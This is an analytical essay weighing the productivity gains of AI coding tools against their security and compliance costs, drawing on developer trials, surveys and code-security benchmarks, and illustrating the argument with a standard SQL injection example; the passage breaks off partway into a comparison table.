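# Do the security and compliance costs of AI-written code cancel its productivity gains?

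## What the claim says and what it would take to prove it

AI-written code is code that a language model produces, as a suggested line, a chat answer or the finished work of an automated agent. Many software companies now get much of their new code this way, mainly because the tools write faster than people do. Critics object that people still have to check and repair the code, account for it to auditors and regulators, and deal with break-ins caused by flaws they missed. Some argue that this work takes up all the time the tools saved.

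Even companies that sell the tools accept part of this claim. In *Beyond code generation*, a guide on the blog of the code-hosting site GitHub, Liffen and Holleran (2026) write, "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." (They then recommend GitHub's own AI product for the surrounding work.) Hale (2026), in *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner*, reported similar findings from an industry study. But the claim that faster writing leaves the rest of the job as slow as before is fairly modest, and it is easy to mistake it for the much bolder claim that security and compliance costs cancel the gain.

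### How AI tools write code

The oldest method is completion, in which the tool proposes the next line or function as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. With a chat tool, the programmer describes a problem, gets back a block of code and pastes it into the project. In both cases, a person inserts each piece of code.

A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for working inside a code base, takes over that step too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues explain in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) that the agent can read and edit files and run ordinary command-line programs, and that the output of each step goes back into the model's input. So the agent can compile what it wrote, read the error message and try again. The developer hands over a task in plain language and may get back a finished change across a dozen files.

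Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI tool and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase in early 2025. It is hard to study because a log of a coding session doesn't show whether anybody read the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures who wrote the code. It collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to record them, and counts a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines that the developer finally saved to the project. By that measure, 41.1% of sessions were vibe coding, and the monthly share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% some months later. But the measure also includes sessions in which a developer studied every line and changed none. In 36.7% of the vibe-coding sessions, the user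 behaved as what the paper calls an expert nitpicker, carefully correcting the agent's output. The share of code an agent wrote is therefore a poor guide to how closely the developer checked it, which is what security depends on.

Nobody has measured how much code comes from AI across the industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out, and the published figures count different things.

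A pull request is a proposed change that a developer or an agent submits for review before it becomes part of a project. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million in one month. A one-line fix counts as much as a new application, and GitHub can only count agents it detects, so Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes the figure as a floor.

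Surveys come closer to measuring the share of code written by AI, but they rely on people's estimates. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports their average estimates for the previous month's code: about 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written with some AI help, and 27% written by hand. These add up to 112%, partly because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer ranges, so the survey can't support a more precise figure than "about half". The shares also vary widely by language and region. Developers who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand, and only around 16% of developers in Europe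 left more than four fifths of their code to agents, about half the share in East Asia.

Google's figure is higher. It says AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code. Agents wrote 55.3% of the lines committed by the early adopters whom Baumann and colleagues followed. These estimates are rough, but they are high enough that even a small extra cost per change would matter.

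### From a request to a patch

Writing code is only one stage of changing software. Suppose an online shop wants a page where customers can look up an order by typing the confirmation code from their receipt. A product manager writes the request. A developer or an agent writes the code and opens a pull request. Automatic tests run, and a second developer reads the change, asks questions and perhaps sends it back. After approval, the firm merges the change and releases it to customers. Months later somebody may find a flaw, and the firm must then write a patch and review, test and release it. If customers run the software on their own machines, each must also install the patch.

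Agents have made writing code much faster. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* divides software development into eight stages, from intent to maintenance, and identifies verifying and reviewing agents' work as the bottleneck at most companies. Develocity sells software for that part of the process, so it has an incentive to reach this conclusion, but independent evidence points to the same bottleneck.

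### Security flaws and how researchers count them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software's owner did not permit. The order page is a good place to see one. Shops keep orders in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL, and a hurried programmer might build the command by gluing the customer's input into it:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
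```

A customer who types `K7F2` gets order K7F2. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the page hands over every order in the shop. This is SQL injection. The repair takes one line, which sends the input separately so that the database treats it as a value and never as part of the command:

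```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?", (code,))
```

Both versions work when an honest customer uses the page, and both pass a test that enters a valid code and an invalid one. A developer who judges software by whether it runs can therefore easily ship the bad version.

Security specialists catalogue such flaws in several ways. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of flaw, in which SQL injection is CWE-89. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a register of particular flaws in particular products. CVE-2023-34362 is an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, and criminals used it in 2023 to steal data from organisations that ran MOVEit. The flaw in the shop's private website would usually not get a CVE number, so the register omits many flaws in custom software. The OWASP Top 10, from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application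 Security Project, ranks much broader categories of risk in web applications, including injection and broken access control, which means that users can reach things they shouldn't.

Researchers mostly use one of two methods to find flaws in bulk. One is static analysis, which inspects code without running it. A good analyser would flag the glued-together command above. It might also flag a harmless command whose input comes from a fixed menu, and it would probably miss a page that shows any logged-in customer every other customer's orders, because the code looks normal unless one knows the shop's rules. Baumann and colleagues used static analysis, running an analyser on each project before and after a change and counting the new warnings.

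An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. Sun and colleagues sent SQL injection and other malicious inputs to running applications and checked for visible damage, such as leaked records. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but a program that survives may still be vulnerable to other attacks, so the share of programs that survive is an upper bound on the share that are secure. A count of analyser warnings and a rate of successful attacks are therefore different quantities, and comparing one study's warnings with another's successful attacks has little meaning.

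### The offset argument

Critics seldom write their whole argument down. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The gross gain from AI coding tools is limited.
2. AI-written code brings more flaws than the code it replaces.
3. Finding and fixing those flaws costs scarce labour.
4. Laws and audits add work that grows with the amount of code.
5. Automation cannot remove these costs.
6. So the costs consume much or all of the gain.

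The gain is limited because developers spend only part of their time writing code. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week also fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Self-reported hours are weak evidence in either direction, and ten hours a week is still a lot for a quarter of developers to save.

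Testing the claim about extra flaws requires comparing AI-written code with the code the firm would otherwise have shipped. Finding that AI-written code is often insecure proves little if the firm's own developers would have made the same mistakes on the same task.

There is already good evidence for scarce labour from inside companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This extra work offset part of the gain, but reviewers look for every kind of defect, so the study doesn't show how much of the work was about security.

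In the premise about laws and audits, "grows" covers only work that increases with the number of changes or flaws. It excludes a yearly audit that a firm must pass anyway, because the firm pays for that whoever writes the code. The premise that automation "cannot remove" the work is stronger than necessary, since the critics need only show that automatic checking would leave a large part of it. This is also the premise that progress in AI is most likely to weaken, because the same models that write code can review it.

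Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of them contains a quantity. AI-written code could have twice as many flaws, each needing expensive human attention, and the total cost could still be a tenth of the value of the time saved. To prove the conclusion, someone has to express the gain and the costs in the same unit and subtract one from the other.

### Net gain and offset

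The gross gain is the working time or output that the tools add before any later costs come off. The rest is subtraction and division:

> **Net gain** = gross gain − (tool costs + added checking + added repair + added compliance work + added incident costs)
>
> **Offset** = everything in the brackets ÷ gross gain

If a hypothetical team saves 100 hours a month and the items in the brackets add up to 60 hours, the offset is partial, at 60%. The net gain is 40 hours, so the team should keep its AI tools. If the items add up to 100 hours, the offset is full and there is no net gain. Above 100 hours, the team would do better without AI. The phrase "much or all of the gain" covers both partial and full offsets, even though they call for opposite decisions.

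Only the added security and compliance costs count against the productivity gain, because the team also reviewed and patched its hand-written code. It is also easy to subtract a cost twice. If a study times developers from the start of a task until a colleague approves the result, the measured gain already accounts for review time, and subtracting that time again would exaggerate the offset.

Total flaws can rise even when flaws per change fall. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how a rise in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality controls. If a firm doubles its changes while flaws per change fall by 30%, it still ships 40% more flaws for attackers to exploit. It is less clear whether costs would then cancel a larger share of the productivity gain. Twice the changes may also bring twice the useful output, in which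 case a proportional rise in repair work would leave that share unchanged. But costs could rise faster than output if the same few reviewers face twice the queue, because each further change then waits longer or gets less attention.

The offset also depends on whose costs are counted. After the MOVEit thefts, the program's maker had to write a patch, but many of the costs fell on its customers and on the people whose records were stolen. A firm can therefore truthfully report a sizable net gain even when the offset for everyone together exceeds 100%. Liability law can shift some of those costs to the firm that wrote the code, which raises its offset even though the code is no worse.

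Two cases show how much depends on these definitions. In the first, a team vibe-codes a mock-up of the order page, shows it to investors on a laptop with made-up data, and deletes it. The mock-up may contain the SQL injection flaw, and a static analyser would count it. But no attacker can reach the page and there is nothing on it to steal, so nobody needs to review, patch or certify anything. The offset is only the cost of the tools. Code with a high flaw rate can therefore have almost no offset, as long as it stays a prototype. If the firm puts the mock-up online instead of deleting it, because it seems to work, the code will need the review and repair that the team skipped.

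In the second case, a firm releases AI-written code to customers and stops reviewing it. Its checking costs fall below what it spent before it had AI, so that term of the formula turns negative and raises the net gain. But the firm could have made the same saving by not reviewing hand-written code, so the saving isn't a gain from AI. The costs of the flaws come later, and customers bear some of them. Data from real projects are ambiguous in the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves, but could not tell whether the agent had done better work in the vibe-coding sessions or the developers had checked it less closely. A fair test of the offset argument has to hold the level of checking constant or follow the released code for long enough to count the incidents.

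## How much time AI coding tools save

Researchers have measured productivity gains in at least four ways: time per task, tasks completed, pull requests merged, and value delivered. Suppose an agent cuts the time a developer at the online shop needs to build the order page from four hours to two. If the product manager has no second request ready, the number of tasks completed that day stays the same. If the developer submits the page as three small pull requests instead of one, the number of merged pull requests triples, but the amount of work delivered is the same. If the developer spends the two spare hours on a sales dashboard that nobody opens, the number of tasks completed doubles, but the value delivered to the shop doesn't change. A developer who takes as long as before but uses the agent to write better tests delivers more value without saving time.

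METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has worked out how far apart such measures can drift. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two:

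> gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gain in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by about 41%. The gap between the speedup and the gain in value widens as the tools improve. When AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the speedup is 67% on the mix of work developers would have done without AI and 200% on the mix they do with it, while value rises by 124%. A developer who reports that last month's work would have taken three times as long without AI can therefore be right while producing little more than twice the value. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Placing the gain in value between the two speedups also assumes that people know where AI helps them, and METR's own experiments give some reason to doubt that.

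### The Copilot experiments

Much of the early research goes back to one experiment, which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, GitHub's researchers had 95 developers write a web server in JavaScript. Those with access to Copilot, GitHub's completion tool, finished in 55.8% less time than the control group. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes this as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the gain. A developer who needs only 44.2% of the time can do 2.26 times as much work in the same hours, an increase of 126%.

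The task was close to ideal for AI because it was small and self-contained, the participants could see the tests their program had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it had a commercial interest in a favourable result. The result shows that a completion tool could save a lot of time on a suitable job, but it provides little evidence of how much of a working week consists of such jobs.

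Cui and colleagues tested Copilot on ordinary work in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain came mostly from junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their code base had little or no measurable speedup. According to *Engineering Signals*, weekly pull requests rose more at Microsoft (12.9–21.8%) than at Accenture (7.5–8.7%).

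These experiments randomly assigned thousands of participants doing real work, and they remain some of the best evidence that the tools raise output. Their weakness is that developers decide what counts as one task or one pull request, and AI may change how they divide the work. Higher individual output also does not guarantee faster delivery. By 2024, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, was finding that throughput and stability were worsening even as developers reported personal gains.

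### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used real work and defined each task in advance. The METR researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

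Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each item, whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For the other items, they couldn't use generative AI. Developers recorded their screens, submitted their code for the project's normal review, made the changes the reviewer wanted and reported their hours.

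The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The times include the developers' own rework after review but not the reviewers' time.

Almost everybody had expected the opposite. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers misjudged the tool's effect, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

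In the screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of the AI's output, and the AI's lack of the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. They warn that the trial was too small to put much weight on any one of these.

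In the paper, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the task's forecast length, when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain on the same tasks.

Critics of AI coding tools often apply the 19% slowdown to programming generally, which Becker and colleagues explicitly caution against. Their participants were experts working on mature code they knew intimately, where AI has least to add. The researchers think AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could reverse the result even for experts. The trial also showed that developers can be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down, even after months of use, and this may well remain true if the 19% figure changes.

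### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 the researchers no longer trusted the results as a measure of what AI was doing for developers, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) nevertheless published the raw estimates:

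| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. They are also consistent with savings of more than a third among the returning developers. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is less certain than it looks, because the two intervals overlap a little and the second figure omits six of the original sixteen developers.

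The bigger problem is selection, which happened before random assignment, so randomizing couldn't correct it. Selection began with who took part. To join, developers had to agree to do about half of the submitted work without AI, a much bigger sacrifice for those who rely on the tools than for those who get little out of them. METR was also now offering $50 an hour instead of $150. More developers refused than before, so the sample lost many of those with the highest expectations of AI.

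The developers who did join also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Leaving out a few tasks like these can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a hypothetical developer has eight ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two of the twenty-hour tasks. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of roughly 66%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

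Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Timekeeping also became harder because developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. Logging all of that time against the first task makes AI look slower than it is.

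METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. That follows only if AI helps more for developers who expect more from it and on tasks where they expect it to help more, and such expectations were far off in the first trial. But a developer can overestimate AI's benefit overall and still be right about which tasks suit it best, so METR's reading seems the more likely one. The size of the bias is unclear. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, and it calls the data "very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown.

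A cleaner measurement may no longer be possible. *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, argues that nobody is likely to repeat such experiments now that AI tools are widespread.

### Evidence from late 2026

METR's latest experiment avoids the problem of task selection by giving every participant the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. However, the pilot tested only one task, with a single number to improve, which suits AI well, and nobody worked without AI.

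Access to a stronger coding model made little measurable difference to developers' pull requests in one study. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after it with those of 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Its users also didn't slow down when they lost access. They each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

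Hua also looked at ordinary model upgrades during 2026. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

Better models may still help in ways this data doesn't capture. The merge rate had hardly any room to rise, since developers who switched were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly means that the developer was satisfied. Pull requests also count equally whatever their size, so a developer who used Fable 5 to take on harder work would show no gain.

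The 1.8 and the 1.4 points are compatible because METR measured time on one fixed task, while Hua measured how often developers finished whatever they had chosen to do. Hua's result is evidence against treating a rise in benchmark scores as a rise in finished work. Both studies compare a stronger model with a weaker one, so neither shows how much time the weaker one was already saving.

The boldest recent estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's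 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The estimate also measures the progress of a research programme staffed by people who build the tools, and can't be converted into hours saved at an ordinary software firm.

No trial has yet compared developers using the models of late 2026 with developers using none, so the available trials probably understate what current tools can do, perhaps by a lot.

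### What developers report, and why the studies don't add up

Surveys are more recent than trials and show larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One would expect this gap if people use AI partly for things that weren't worth doing before.

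Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

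*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 people at a technology company, conducted in May 2025 while METR's first trial was still running. Of these, 44 put their productivity gain at 25% or more. The respondents worked in different jobs from METR's open-source experts and may have gained more. But METR's participants also reported a gain, even though their measured times showed a loss.

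Automatic logs don't rely on developers' memory, but they can be hard to interpret. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of records from 800 users of JetBrains' code editors, half of whom used its AI assistant. The number of characters typed grew by an average of 587 a month among AI users and 75 among the others. Deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users and by fewer than 8 among the others. The extra typing could reflect more finished work or more false starts.

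Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, set out to compare the whole literature and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used about five. Even "time to complete a task" could mean a direct measurement, a percentage that a developer estimated, a rating on a scale or a remark in an interview. Wittig and colleagues judged that pooling the results statistically wasn't currently feasible. Results such as 26% more tasks, 19% more time per task and a threefold speedup recalled from memory can't be sensibly averaged. They found that results were often positive, but more consistently so when researchers asked for opinions than when they took measurements or ran statistical tests.

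The best controlled evidence supports the claim that the gain is limited, but it comes from tests of outdated tools and from a trial whose researchers think it missed the biggest gains. The evidence for very large gains is more recent but consists mainly of self-reports and special cases. An ordinary firm in late 2026 seems likely to save time on many coding tasks, but any precise percentage would be a guess.

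### From faster coding to faster delivery

A firm that knew exactly how much faster its developers wrote code would still have to work out what that did to the whole job. Suppose that delivering a change takes 100 hours of work, of which writing code is 30 and review is 20. The other 50 go on planning, testing, meetings and release. AI makes writing twice as fast:

| Hours of work | Before AI | Faster writing | Faster writing, longer review |
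|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** | **100** |

Doubling the speed of writing saves 15% of the total. If review then grows by three quarters, from 20 hours to 35, the saving is gone. In general, with *w* as the share of time spent writing, *k* as the factor by which writing speeds up, *r* as the share spent on review and *g* as the growth in review:

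> **Share of time saved** = *w*(1 − 1/*k*) − *rg*

In the table, the net saving is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0. Even if the AI wrote code instantly, the first term would be only 30% of the total time. With a tenfold speedup in coding, it would be 27%.

The 30% is only an illustration, but there is reason to think the real share was modest before AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite an older study of Microsoft's Visual Studio in which developers spent just 25% of their time in the editor, including time spent reading and debugging code. At that share, doubling the speed of all editor work would save 12.5% of their total time.

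This argument is weak because it treats *w* as fixed. Treating writing as a separate part of the job was reasonable when the tools only completed lines, but agents also read the code base, run tests and look for the cause of a failure. If they cover work that takes 60 of the 100 hours and halve that time, the saving is 30%, and review would have to grow by 150% to cancel it. The maximum gain therefore rises as agents take over more of the job.

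The net saving in the formula also depends heavily on the extra review that Chen and Stratton observed. In the example, a firm that saves 15 hours keeps 13 of them if its review time grows by a tenth, but loses five hours overall if its review time doubles. How much review a firm needs depends partly on how many flaws the code contains.

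## How often AI-written code is insecure, and why

On the main published security tests, the best AI models fail about a third to three quarters of the tasks. Most of that range comes from differences between the tests.

### Two ways of measuring

The easier way to measure how often AI-written code is insecure is to have a model write many short samples and run static analysis on each. One set of rules can check thousands of samples, but the rules work better for some languages and frameworks than for others, as von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoBaxBuilder*. Static analysis also can't show whether the code works as intended.

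The alternative is to run exploit tests against a working program that the model has built. The tests go through the program's public interface, so the same SQL injection test can run against a Python version and a Rust version. However, somebody has to write tests for each new kind of program, which takes an expert about three hours, according to von Arx and colleagues.

A program that does nothing is very hard to break into. Studies that use exploit tests therefore usually report a joint score, which counts only programs that both work and resist attack:

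> **Joint score** = tasks where the code passes all functional tests and all security tests ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the shop's order page. Eighty of them work, and 50 of those also withstand the attacks, so the joint score is 50%. Of the other 50 versions, 30 work but are vulnerable, and 20 don't work. Among the 80 working versions, 62.5% withstand the attacks, and this figure matters more to a firm that tests its code before releasing it.

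Passing exploit tests doesn't prove that a program is safe. Von Arx and colleagues used AI to write a second set of tests for BaxBench, which has 28 small web applications and exploit tests that security experts wrote by hand. When they ran both sets on the same programs, the new tests marked more than twice as many as insecure. To check whether the new tests were wrong, the researchers read all 71 new attacks and found only one that was unsound. They also dropped attacks that overload a program, because these often raised false alarms. The new tests included more thorough versions of the same kind of attack for 11 of the applications and covered additional types of flaw for six. However, they missed 164 programs that the experts' tests had marked as insecure, mostly for storing passwords in plain text. Published scores from exploit tests are therefore probably too high, and nobody knows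 by how much.

### Veracode's tests of short functions

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021), an early study of GitHub Copilot, found that about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has since run a much larger series of tests. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models passed 56% of the tasks in 2026, up from 55% a year earlier.

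Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) tests models on 80 tasks. In each, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. A programmer could write each function securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode then checks the result for known flaws with its own static analyser.

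The results vary enormously by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Tasks passed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with an unsafe algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user forges entries in the program's log | 12% |

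The pass rate would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only the first two types of flaw, and about 14% if it had tested only the last two. The 56% therefore depends as much on Veracode's choice of flaws as on the models. Each type accounts for 20 tasks, so the four rates in the table should average 56%, but they average 49%. Perhaps the breakdown covers a different set of models from the headline figure.

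Pass rates also varied by programming language. Models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks. In the spring round, they passed 58% of the C# tasks and 57% of the JavaScript tasks. The choice of model made less difference. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones, and large models did hardly better than small ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, five points more than the rest.

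Veracode has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ends by recommending several of its own products. The release discloses that Veracode tested models without an agent's tools or any human review, so the 56% describes first drafts. Veracode also reports that almost all of the code compiles, but code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so these results don't show how much of the code is both correct and secure.

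Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) wrongly applies the result to whole code bases. It says "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase" because AI now writes about half of all committed code at firms that use it. But Veracode chose every task because it could introduce a particular flaw, and much of the code in an ordinary program could not. A function that works out the shop's delivery charges, for instance, builds no database commands and displays no text from strangers.

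### Tests on working programs

In BaxBench, models write each of the 28 applications in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best in von Arx and colleagues' evaluation. 81% of its programs worked, and 60% both worked and survived the experts' attacks. A much smaller run in October 2026, reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), had about the same result. A model wrote each application once, without a security reminder. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked, and 17 (61%) both worked and survived the attacks.

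BaxBench's applications are tiny, though, averaging about two functions that outsiders can call. Von Arx and colleagues built 40 new ones, most of them larger, and tested them with the stricter AI-written attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet still produced working programs 83% of the time, but its joint score fell to 36%, and to 25% on the largest applications.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that is closer to what developers do at work. In each task, an agent adds a feature to a real open-source project. Each feature was one that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the open-source agent SWE-Agent produced working code 57% of the time and secure code 11.8% of the time. The secure share averaged below 10% across the 12 combinations of agent and model.

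Endor Labs, a security vendor, keeps a more recent ranking based on SusVibes. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Cursor running GPT-5.5 led in April 2026, scoring 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. In a later version of the table, the best secure score was 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5, according to *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a blog post by the software vendor Uvik. Fable 5.1 has since moved to the top on both measures, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*. Each score is uncertain by two to three points, according to Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, so small differences between neighbours in the ranking mean little.

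The Last Secure Code Benchmark, from October 2026, is the broadest of these tests. Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, most of them from the public CVE register, and removed the code that contained each one. They removed a function, whole files or a large part of the project, which gave three versions of each task and 450 tasks in total, across seven languages. The removed code averaged 155 lines at the smallest size and 4,120 at the largest. An agent has to write the missing code from a specification that describes only what the code should do. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether the original kind of attack succeeds. The researchers confirmed that the project with the known fix passed both sets of tests for every task, so every task has a secure solution.

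Five of the six frontier agents produced working code on about 90% of the tasks, and the sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 73.6%. Far less of the code both worked and was secure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.1% of solutions worked and 24.7% were also secure, so an attack succeeded against about 72% of its working code. Even Fable 5 secured only around 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes. The agents failed on different tasks. At least one produced working, secure code on 44.0% of the tasks, but all six did so on only 19 of the 450.

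Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models. Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tests and specifications, but it ranked in the middle of the six, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

### Why the figures differ

| Test | What the model writes | What counts as a pass | Best score |
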